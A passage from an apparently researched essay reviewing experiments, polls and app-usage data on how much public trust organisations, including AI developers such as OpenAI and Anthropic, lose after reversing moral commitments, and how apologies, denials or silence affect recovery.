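| | Business | 4.78 | 2.13 | 2.65 |
| Directors paid for sex in poor countries | Nonprofit helping women | 5.63 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| | Nonprofit helping the environment | 5.69 | 3.61 | 2.08 |
| | Business | 4.88 | 3.30 | 1.58 |
| Supplier abused workers and used child labour | Nonprofit | 6.01 | 2.64 | 3.37 |
| | Business | 5.06 | 2.36 | 2.70 |

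Trust in the nonprofits fell further than trust in the businesses every time, and participants found the offence less consistent with what they expected of a nonprofit. In the second experiment, trust fell most for the nonprofit whose mission was to protect women. A reputation for competence did not reduce the loss of trust. Both types of organisation lost less trust when only one employee had known about the abuse, but the gap between them did not narrow.

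Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people penalise nonprofits more harshly, but their results are also consistent with a milder interpretation. Trust in the nonprofits started higher than trust in the business and ended level with it or slightly above. Perhaps participants judged each organisation by the offence alone, in which case trust would fall further for whichever started higher. Changes in trust only loosely matched changes in what participants said they would do. Their willingness to buy from the shop fell further for the nonprofit in the fraud experiment, but in the other two only their willingness to recommend it did.

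The wrongdoing in the experiments also differs from a broken promise. Fraud and child labour are wrong whoever is responsible, whereas many people see nothing wrong with a company seeking profit or military contracts until they learn that it promised not to. Hornsey and colleagues removed the statement "This company keeps promises" from their trust questionnaire because it didn't suit their scenarios.

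A later study suggests the opposite. *Expectancy violations after moral transgressions* (Yakut and Gökbunar, 2024) reports two experiments, the first with real organisations and the second with invented ones. Participants generally judged nonprofits more leniently and criticised businesses more harshly. With only 111 and 164 participants, these experiments are weaker evidence than those of Hornsey and colleagues, and they concerned moral judgments and vindictive comments online. The two sets of results may also be compatible, because if only trust after the offence is considered, nonprofits in the GlobalDress experiments did as well as businesses or slightly better.

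### How much a good explanation recovers

Kreps and colleagues found that a leader could say little to escape the charge of hypocrisy. Political scientists have been more optimistic about explanations. Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, tested justifications, in which a politician accepts responsibility for a change and gives a good reason for it. He measured the effects in standard deviations, which compare the size of a change with the usual spread of people's ratings. A fall of 0.4 standard deviations takes an average rating down to a level that about two-thirds of people would normally exceed.

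In Robison's first experiment, 1,550 American adults read about a candidate's position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. A candidate who switched sides without explanation scored 0.30 below one who had been consistent. When the candidate said the change would make the system fairer, the gap shrank to 0.15. When he instead weighed the bill's benefits against its costs, the gap was 0.26.

The second experiment, with 1,078 people, concerned a member of Congress who voted differently on patent reform than he had promised. When he gave no explanation, he scored 0.40 lower than a politician whose record on the bill went unmentioned. The gap shrank to 0.04 when he said new information had changed his mind, and to 0.15 when he appealed to his conscience. Robison also included a politician whom fact-checkers had cleared of changing position. That politician still scored 0.28 lower, so an accusation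 can evidently do much of the damage of a real reversal.

Of the four justifications, only new information offset the whole penalty for changing position, and one barely helped. It isn't clear why the successful ones worked. Robison expected them to persuade people of the new position or improve their view of the politician's motives, but he found limited evidence of persuasion and almost none that people saw the motives more favorably. In the immigration experiment, participants who heard an explanation, if anything, attributed the change more to political self-interest.

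These results look more hopeful than those of Kreps and colleagues, partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Robison compared politicians who explained a switch with politicians who did not. In the design Fradera describes, every politician gave a reason, so the extra penalty for abandoning a moral position remained even after an explanation. The teams also measured different outcomes, and Robison combined a general rating with traits such as intelligence and leadership but did not ask about hypocrisy. People may come to like a politician again and still think him a hypocrite.

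The most important difference is probably how the original position was presented. The politicians in Robison's research had supported or opposed a bill, or said how they would vote, without calling it a matter of principle. A developer would resemble them if it said it would keep its models closed because this suited its business. A developer that said it would be wrong to build models it could not make safe is closer to the moral leaders in the experiments by Kreps and colleagues, and should expect to regain less trust by explaining a reversal.

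The penalty for reversing a position may depend partly on how much time has passed. In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller found that the penalty varied by issue and weakened over time.

Another limitation of Robison's early experiments was that participants heard only the politician's side. *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (Robison, 2021) corrected this in three later experiments with more than 4,600 participants by adding critics who alleged a selfish motive, such as a wish to please campaign donors. Two of the cases were real reversals by US senators, Kirsten Gillibrand on gun control and Bob Corker on tax cuts.

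An explanation on its own improved ratings in two of the four cases Robison tested. When a critic alleged a selfish motive, ratings were lower than with the explanation alone in all four cases, and lower than with no explanation in three. The allegation itself may have done the harm, so this doesn't prove that explaining backfired, because no group heard the allegation without the explanation. Allegations from neutral experts did more damage than those from political rivals, but even rivals with an obvious interest in attacking the politician cancelled out the benefit of an explanation.

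### Does a principled developer lose more than a rival that promised nothing?

People sometimes conclude from findings like these that a developer is better off making no moral promises. Their argument depends on four premises.

1. People expect better conduct from a developer that has made moral promises than from a rival that has made none.
2. If both then do the same thing, such as taking on weapons work, the developer that promised not to falls further short of what people expected.
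3. The further a company falls short of expectations, the more trust it loses.
4. The rival paid no price earlier for making no promise.

If the first three premises are true, the developer that made the promise loses more trust than its rival. It ends up worse off than the rival only if it also loses whatever advantage the promise gave it, and the fourth premise determines how large that advantage was.

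There is good evidence that people expect more of charities. In the GlobalDress experiments, participants trusted the nonprofits 0.75 to 0.95 points more before they heard of any offence. But a profit-seeking company's safety pledge is a weaker signal than charitable status, and it raises expectations only among people who have heard of it.

The developer that made the promise would probably also fall further short of expectations. The nonprofits' offences surprised participants more than identical ones from a business. The gap could be wider for AI developers, because the promise may be the only reason anyone objects to the conduct. It would be narrower among people who assume that every company drops its principles once they become expensive.

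The evidence that disappointed expectations reduce trust is weaker. Hornsey and colleagues found that the people who were most surprised also lost the most trust, but the researchers did not vary surprise independently, so something else could explain both. Teeny and colleagues did vary it, but they measured hypocrisy, not trust. Hornsey and colleagues also review stock market studies in which a record of good works protected companies from some of the damage of later bad news. That protection can disappear or reverse when people think the good works were insincere, which is a risk for any developer whose safety promises look like marketing.

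Avoiding a firm moral promise can also lose public support. *On being honest about dishonesty* (2023), by Elizabeth Huppert and colleagues, reports six studies, with 3,545 participants, of how people judge those who take firm or flexible positions on lying. In one study, described by Big Think, some participants read that a fictional politician from their own party considered lying always wrong, and others that he considered it sometimes acceptable. All of them then learned that he had lied about where his campaign donations came from. Participants thought the strict politician was more hypocritical, but they also thought he was more moral and were more willing to vote for him. The lie damaged his reputation, but the flexible politician had already lost support because of his position on lying.

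A developer that says nothing about weapons hasn't gone as far as a politician who says that lying can be acceptable, so silence may damage trust less than open flexibility does. Still, the result undermines the idea that avoiding moral commitments protects a company's reputation. Overall, the evidence gives fair support to the claim that a principled developer loses more trust after a reversal, but little support to the claim that it ends up less trusted than its rival.

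The exception may be people who gave the developer something because of its promise. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, by O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, proposes that people see hypocrisy when someone enjoys moral benefits they don't deserve. A developer that attracted staff, donations or political goodwill with a promise usually keeps what it gained after dropping the promise, while a rival that promised nothing never received those benefits. People who took a job or gave money because of the promise could therefore trust the developer less than its rival, even if the wider public does not.

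### "Our competitors are racing ahead"

Developers that drop a promise often cite competition, as Anthropic and Google both did. No study cited here tested this justification for an AI developer, so its likely effect has to be inferred from the experiments about politicians and other individuals.

If the public hears the argument as an appeal to outside circumstances, the developer may look braver but no less hypocritical, as the leaders did in the work of Kreps and colleagues. Similarly, in Vaughan-Johnston's third experiment, thinking about Kevin's situation did not clearly help him once he had made sweets a moral issue. Some people will instead hear a purely commercial reason for giving up a principle, and Fradera reports that audiences are especially harsh on leaders who abandon a moral position for practical reasons.

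Developers can avoid sounding purely commercial by making a moral case for a reversal, as Anthropic did when it argued that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. This might persuade people that the new policy is right, but in the experiments by Kreps and colleagues, even people who agreed with a leader's new position thought the leader was hypocritical for changing.

In Robison's experiments, new information was the only reason that fully repaired the damage, so the developer would do best if people accepted competition as new information. Anthropic would find that difficult to argue, because it had already considered dangerous rivals in its 2023 policy and rejected them as an excuse. It could more plausibly say that it had since learned how ambiguous safety tests are and how little regulation to expect. A developer in this position should probably put what it has learned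 first and competition second.

Critics can also reply that the company did it for the money. Robison's later experiments suggest that such an accusation can wipe out the benefit of an explanation, even when the accuser is a rival with motives of its own. AI developers rarely get to explain themselves unopposed, because journalists, former employees and competitors comment on their decisions within hours. The competition argument would most likely win back some approval among people who hear only the company's side, but very little among those who also hear its critics. Both groups would probably still think the company hypocritical.

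Even people who accept that competition justified one reversal have reason to expect another whenever competition gets tougher. They may be less surprised and less angry when it comes, but until then they will rely less on the developer's promises.

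## What polls and user behaviour show after reversals

Experiments about politicians and fashion shops can only suggest how people will react to an AI developer. Polls and app data are about the developers themselves, but nobody controlled what people had heard or what else happened that month.

These sources measure three outcomes. Stated trust is what people tell pollsters. App use covers downloads, deletions and daily users. Protest covers boycotts, angry reviews and demonstrations meant to pressure a company. Each can change without the others. People may keep using a product they distrust, or delete it in anger and reinstall it a month later. A few thousand protesters can also attract a lot of attention while most customers notice nothing.

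### A year of stated trust

The polling company Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust leading AI brands to do the right thing. It calculates net trust by subtracting the share who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares April 2025 with April 2026. The table gives the report's figures for five of the ten brands, with the levels of trust from March and April 2026.

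| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust over the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

The changes in trust don't match which companies broke promises. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and signed a controversial military contract during that year, yet it lost less trust than Perplexity, an AI search company that fell 5.4 points without any comparable dispute. Gemini gained the most, although Google had dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. Any immediate damage from that decision would already have lowered the April 2025 figure. People may also not connect a chatbot with its parent company's principles. Americans' net trust in ChatGPT was 18 points, twice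 their net trust in OpenAI, its developer.

OpenAI's fall of 2.2 points is also small enough to be chance. Morning Consult's monthly samples range from 700 to 5,000 people per brand, so suppose it interviewed 2,000 about OpenAI each April. Score each person +1 for trust, −1 for distrust and 0 for no opinion. With 32% trusting and 23% distrusting, the average score is 0.09, or 9 points of net trust. The variance of the scores is the share of people with an opinion minus the square of the average:

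0.55 − 0.09² = 0.542

Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.65 points for one wave. This is roughly how far the result would typically stray by chance if Morning Consult repeated the survey with different people. A change between two separate waves contains the error of both, so if opinion was similarly divided a year earlier, its standard error is

√(1.65² + 1.65²) ≈ 2.3 points

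The fall is smaller than one standard error. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 2. Even with 5,000 people in each wave, the standard error would be 1.5, and the fall could still be due to chance. By the same calculation, Anthropic's gain of 1.4 could also be due to chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for Gemini's gain or xAI's loss.

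A reversal's effect on trust is harder to detect in national polls because many people have no opinion of the company. Only about 26% of respondents had a view of Anthropic, so a 10-point fall in net trust among them would lower the national figure by only 2.6 points.

### Party, age and newer polls

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies, placed OpenAI 68th in 2024, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), and 68th again in 2026. But Axios reported that Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic ranked 15th in 2026, with a partisan gap of 1 point. It was new to the poll, according to The Washington Times (2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether its reputation had risen or fallen.

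Democrats began losing trust in the AI industry four months before OpenAI's military contract, though the contract may have turned them against OpenAI in particular. Laughlin's average for ten AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while it stayed near 18 among Republicans.

The party pattern was different when Gallup asked about businesses in general. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Republicans were still the most trusting party group, but their trust fell furthest, from 41% to 35%. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. The share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Respondents may have been thinking of banks or employers, so the poll describes the general mood in which people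 judge AI developers but is weak evidence about any one of them.

More recent polls show that mood can shift quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Net favourability rose 10 points in that month, more than four times the change in OpenAI's net trust over a year.

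In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% did not trust Sam Altman, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The result is surprising because Anthropic had been praised for months for standing up to the Pentagon, but people who have never heard of Amodei can truthfully say they don't trust him, and most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring.

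### The Pentagon episode

The sharpest change in user behaviour came in late February 2026, after a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and the military used its model Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

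On 26 February, Amodei refused to give up the exceptions, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "we cannot in good conscience accede". He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He did not object to military work in general. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

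On Friday President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon announced that it would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Amodei said the Pentagon had never before applied that label to an American company. The Pentagon confirmed the designation in a letter on 4 March, and Anthropic went to court. Fortune (2026) reported that on the same Friday, hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

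OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said the contract protected three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared staff involved. The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that did not cover the location, browsing and financial data that brokers sell, which was close to the gap Amodei had described.

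Users reacted within a day. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than on Friday. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday and doubled again on Sunday. US downloads of Claude grew by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the country.

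Altman responded on Monday 2 March in a message to staff that he also posted publicly. He wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", but he did not say that OpenAI had been wrong to make the deal. The same day, OpenAI published additional terms that prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data, and excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless they signed a new agreement. The parties had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it when Axios reported the change.

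### How many people left

Uninstalls rose by 295%, but Lee doesn't say how many there were, and a small daily total can quadruple without much effect on the number of users. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were down only 2% compared with the previous week, so much of the weekend fall was probably routine. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

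Downloads changed less than the headlines suggested. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Similarweb, another tracking company, estimated that downloads instead rose by 3.67% on Sunday, according to Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads*.

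Claude's rise looks large partly because it started with a small audience. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times bigger, so Claude could have doubled its own by attracting fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users, even if none of them stopped using ChatGPT. Claude was also climbing before Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand. It ranked 124th among iPhone apps in late January and spent most of February in the top 20.

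The protest was visible but involved a small share of users. A campaign called QuitGPT said more than 1.5 million people had taken part. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) explains that this included people who had only shared a boycott message or registered on the website. Even if all of them had cancelled, they would have made up about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) puts at 900 million. Demonstrators also gathered in San Francisco on 3 March.

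Polls about the dispute measured whose side people took, not whether they trusted the companies. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, in which 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The researchers described the dispute before asking, so the results include the opinions of people who had just learned of it.

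### Did OpenAI go back on a promise?

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. The new version still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop weapons or injure people, but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted clearer rules and wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

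By February 2026, the rule had been gone for two years. In June 2025, OpenAI had also won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The new agreement extended military work to classified networks but did not break any promise still in force.

The old rule was not a founding commitment either. It governed how customers could use OpenAI's products, and companies often revise such terms. A user who chose ChatGPT because of the ban could reasonably have felt misled when OpenAI quietly removed it in 2024. That removal would be a better test of how people react to a reversal, but there is little data for a before-and-after comparison. The Axios Harris Poll did not include OpenAI until a few months later.

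Some people probably did see the 2026 agreement as a reversal. Altman had supported Anthropic's position that morning, and by night OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as a supplier. QuitGPT also accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety, which recalls the company's founding promise. Others may simply have objected to helping the military, whatever OpenAI had said before. The episode is therefore good evidence that some users will act on a moral objection to an AI developer, but weaker evidence of how users respond to broken promises.

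Anthropic, on the other hand, really had dropped a central commitment, its general promise to pause, two days before Amodei's refusal. In the following days it gained users and praise. Digiday suggested that the public was responding to the visible dispute rather than the details of the policy. That is consistent with how few Americans have any opinion of Anthropic, but it doesn't prove that the policy change did no harm. Anthropic might have gained even more without the change, or it might have lost the trust of experts, a group too small to noticeably affect a national poll.

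### How long the reaction lasted

The surge in ChatGPT uninstalls lasted longer than a weekend. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing — and may cause problems for OpenAI’s IPO* reports later Sensor Tower figures that show uninstalls up 413% in March and 132% in April compared with the same months of 2025.

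These increases overstate the reaction, because ChatGPT had many more users to lose than a year before. Its monthly users had grown by 78% in April. If that is also growth since the previous April, and both figures cover the same markets, a constant rate of leaving would by itself have raised uninstalls by 78%. The rate per user was therefore higher by a factor of

2.32 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 1.3

or about 30%. User growth for March would have to lie somewhere between January's 168% and April's 78%, which implies that the rate that month was two to three times as high as in 2025. Most of the excess had gone by April. The remaining 30% may have nothing to do with the Pentagon, since people had more good chatbots to switch to than in 2025.

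Slower-moving measures show ChatGPT losing popularity after the episode, though mostly to Google. YouGov, another polling company, asks recent users of generative AI which tool they like using most. In its *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points between February and July, while Gemini gained 6.8 points and Claude only 0.8. Anger about military work is unlikely to explain a move to Google, which had dropped its own weapons ban a year earlier. Google had also promoted Gemini heavily during those months.

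Claude kept some of its new audience. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* compares a January survey with one taken about four months later. Awareness of Claude rose from about 27% to 39%, and active use from about 5% to 9%. Among people earning over $100,000, use of Claude doubled from 8.5% to 17.1%, while use of ChatGPT fell from about 68% to 63%. ChatGPT's overall lead remained stable. The dispute probably introduced many people to Claude, but Anthropic had also released several popular business products around that time, which well-paid professionals are the most likely to encounter at work.

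People's opinions of the brands did not match the download rankings for long, and may never have. When YouGov later measured general impressions among people who had heard of each brand, ChatGPT had a net score of 22.4 and Claude 15.2, compared with an average of 10.4 for AI brands.

### What else could explain these figures

Attributing these changes to a reversal requires estimating what would have happened without it. That is unusually hard here because the two companies' actions affected each other. Claude would normally be a useful comparison for ChatGPT, since both are exposed to the same news about AI, but the dispute raised Claude's numbers on the same days that it lowered ChatGPT's. The gap between them therefore combines Anthropic's gain with OpenAI's loss. Anthropic also changed its own policy that week, which makes its gain harder to interpret.

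Other events also happened on those days. The United States attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February, the day of the 295% jump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. The attack may have made people angrier about a military contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Lee mentions a new Claude feature for importing a chatbot's memory, which made it easier to switch for any reason.

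Comparisons over a whole year reflect even more events besides the reversal. Laughlin links the fall in trust after October 2025 to news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. ChatGPT was also losing its lead long before the Pentagon agreement. The tracking firm Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*).

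One company's trend can be misleading on its own. Between Morning Consult's two surveys, one before and one after the Pentagon episode, users' emotional connection to ChatGPT fell by 0.41, from 4.06 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. But attachment fell slightly more for Gemini (0.45) and Microsoft's Copilot (0.48), whose developers had no part in the dispute.

Finally, many people had not heard enough to react. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Amodei's refusal. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by the think tank ITIF, reports that 56% had heard little or nothing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and only 12% had heard a lot. More people must have heard about it in the following week. People who follow such news closely differ from others in politics, age and use of AI, so comparing informed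 with uninformed people would not isolate the effect of the news.

### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would need both an experiment that separates people's reactions to a broken promise from their reactions to the conduct that broke it, and a panel survey that tracks trust when a real company changes course.

In the experiment, a researcher would invent an AI developer and assign participants at random to four groups. The first would read neutral facts about the company. The second would also read that it had promised never to work on weapons, the third that it had signed a weapons contract, and the fourth both. All would then rate their trust in the company from 1 to 7. The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

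| | No contract | Weapons contract | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Promise | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The contract alone lowers trust by 0.3 points, because some people dislike weapons work. It lowers trust by 1.1 points when the company had promised to avoid such work, so the reversal accounts for the additional 0.8. The weapons contract column would also show whether a principled developer ends up less trusted than a rival that promised nothing, which the research on politicians and nonprofits leaves open. In this example, the principled developer ends up 0.2 points lower.

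A smaller version could use a real company. All participants would read that Google no longer rules out weapons work, and half would also read its 2018 promise. The researcher could measure behaviour by letting each participant choose one chatbot from a list to use free for a month, then ask about trust again a month later to see how much of the effect remained.

The panel would interview the same people every month about their trust in several developers. Interviewers would also ask which promises they had heard of, so the researcher would know who was aware of a commitment before the company dropped it. After a reversal, the researcher would compare the change in trust in that company with the change for its rivals, leaving out any rival that took part in the same dispute.

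Interviewing the same people each time makes small changes easier to detect, because each person's usual level of trust cancels out. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that kept 93% of its respondents over four months. Their earlier and later answers to four questions about AI had correlations between 0.55 and 0.66. At a correlation of 0.6, a survey would need about 7,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of 2.2 points in OpenAI's net trust. If each wave used different people, it would need about 17,500 per wave. Weighting a sample to make it representative reduces its precision, and a loss of precision as large as the Annenberg survey's would raise the 7,000 to nearly 12,000.

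That would be expensive, but pollsters could learn something sooner from data they already hold. YouGov has tracked AI brands daily since mid-January 2026, so it has about six weeks of readings from before the Pentagon agreement. Its published comparison uses the whole months of February and July. Weekly figures for each brand, split by party, would show whether opinion of ChatGPT dropped suddenly at the end of February or was already declining.

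## Apologies, denials, silence and new promises

A company accused of breaking its word can apologise, deny it, stay silent or promise to do better. A company that apologises admits responsibility and expresses regret, which suggests that it will behave differently. If it denies the accusation, it admits nothing and so gives no sign that it plans to change. Silence, which researchers call reticence, means declining to say whether the accusation is true. A new promise concerns only the future, so a company can make one without admitting wrongdoing. These four responses differ from the justifications Robison tested on politicians, in which the speaker admits the act but defends it.

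None of the experiments on these responses used an AI developer as the offender.

### Apology and denial

An apology can lower trust by confirming guilt and raise it by signalling that the offender means to improve. Kim and colleagues predicted that confirming guilt would do little damage after a competence violation but a lot after an integrity violation, because one dishonest act reveals more about a person than one mistake. They tested this with their filmed job interviews, in which the accountant answers an accusation about a client's tax return. In the apology films, she took full responsibility and said it would not happen again. In the denial films, she blamed the accusation on office politics at her old firm.

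In the first experiment, the accusation remained hearsay. In the second, 444 students watched the same films and then read that the state accountancy board had investigated and either found the applicant guilty or cleared her. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, with the applicant's perceived integrity first in each pair and participants' willingness to hire her second.

| Accusation | Answer | Hearsay only | Found guilty | Cleared |
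|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code | Apology | 5.32 / 4.56 | 4.60 / 4.21 | 5.34 / 5.20 |
| | Denial | 4.27 / 4.22 | 2.62 / 2.85 | 5.07 / 5.31 |
| Cheated on purpose | Apology | 2.73 / 3.57 | 2.63 / 4.07 | 3.39 / 4.38 |
| | Denial | 4.39 / 4.45 | 2.72 / 2.82 | 5.30 / 5.67 |

The prediction held while the accusation was only hearsay. An applicant accused of ignorance scored 1.05 points higher for integrity if she apologised, while one accused of cheating scored 1.66 points higher if she denied it. The effects on hiring were in the same direction but roughly a third to a half as large.

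Participants rated the applicant's competence nearly the same whether she apologised for ignorance (4.56) or denied the accusation (4.46). Only her perceived integrity was clearly higher when she apologised. This does not fit well with the theory that apologies for errors work because people expect the offender to perform better next time. Perhaps participants thought it was honest of her to admit her ignorance.

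In the pilot study, the accusation of cheating cut perceived integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. Measured against those levels, a denial recovered about three-quarters of the loss and an apology about a fifth. These estimates are rough because different students took part in the pilot.

When the board ruled against an applicant who had denied cheating, participants rated her integrity at 2.72, about the same as if she had confessed at the start (2.63). Kim and colleagues found this troubling because it means a guilty person loses little reputation by lying. But participants were much less willing to hire her (2.82) than the applicant who confessed (4.07), so the lie did hurt her when they had to decide whether to rely on her. Confessing falsely also hurt applicants. One who apologised for cheating before the board cleared her scored 3.39 for integrity, compared with 5.30 for one who denied it and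 was cleared.

### Silence

Companies often stay silent on their lawyers' advice. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested this response in the same job interview, with 102 business students as the audience. The applicant said the matter was complex and confidential and that she would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. When she was accused of cheating, her integrity score was 3.57, between the scores for denial (4.41) and apology (2.22). When she was accused of ignorance, silence scored 4.17, about as badly as denial (4.21), while apology scored 4.98.

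Ferrin and colleagues explain this with research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that people believe a statement as they take it in and reject it only later, if they have the time and motivation. Silence gives them no reason to reject the accusation.

Their second experiment comes closer to a reversal by a company. In it, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about Jack Whitfield, the fictional chief executive of a technology firm in financial trouble. He asked staff to take a pay cut averaging 10% and promised to give up shares worth about 10% of his own pay. Staff representatives called his promise a pivotal reason for accepting the cut. A month later, a newspaper reported claims by anonymous insiders that he had received the shares after all, because his contract did not allow the company to withhold them. The two versions of the story differed in whether he had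 known this when he made the promise.

| Perceived integrity (1 to 7) | Apology | Denial | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knew | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| He did not know | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |

Participants' trust in Whitfield depended much more on whether they believed he had known than on how he responded. Those who read that he had known trusted him less, even after his most effective response, than those who read that he had not known trusted him after his least effective one. Among those who read that he had known, trust did not differ significantly between silence and denial. On average, participants considered silence fairly legitimate, but this did not lead them to trust him more.

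Whitfield's apology also shows that someone can apologize for a broken promise without making up for it. He said he deeply regretted the lapse, but he kept the shares and offered his staff nothing in return. The experiment had no version in which he gave away an equivalent sum, so it cannot show whether compensation would have helped.

### When the accused is a company

Experiments on corporate crises have usually favoured apology. Most of them involved accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people tend to put down to incompetence, as Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) point out in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. The companies in these experiments often did more than apologise. In a 1995 experiment by Bradford and Garrett, for example, the apology came with a promise to pay patients' medical bills,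 so that promise may have caused some of the improvement.

To test responses to deliberate wrongdoing, Fuoli and colleagues gave 282 students at Lund University newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company accused of instructing its executives to bribe foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was still under way and the officials denied taking any money. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage showed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either admitted the bribery and apologised, or dismissed the allegations as "groundless".

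The researchers expected apology to do better once there was footage, but it did not. With weak evidence, Renergi scored 3.59 for integrity if it denied the bribery and 2.44 if it apologised. With strong evidence, the scores were 3.16 and 2.43. On participants' willingness to rely on the company, however, the footage cut denial's lead over apology from 0.72 points to 0.15, and the remaining lead could be due to chance.

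The "strong" evidence was not conclusive, however, and participants rated its strength at 4.84 out of 7. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that Swedes, who live in one of the least corrupt countries and tend to trust their courts, may have found the accusation hard to believe.

*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) reports an experiment in which 368 people judged an organisation that had responded to an ethical failure with an apology, an excuse or a refusal. The apology raised trust because it was more credible than the other two responses, but it also lowered trust by making the organisation look more responsible.

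These findings may be compatible. The experiment on Renergi measured the combined result of the two effects, and the damage from admitting responsibility was larger. That damage should shrink as evidence builds up, because a confession adds little when people already assume guilt. The table below offers some support for this. It combines the experiments on deliberate wrongdoing and shows perceived integrity on a scale from 1 to 7.

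| Accused | Evidence | Apology | Denial | Denial's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant (2007) | Hearsay | 2.22 | 4.41 | 2.19 |
| Job applicant (2004) | Hearsay | 2.73 | 4.39 | 1.66 |
| Chief executive (2007) | Anonymous insiders | 2.27 | 2.81 | 0.54 |
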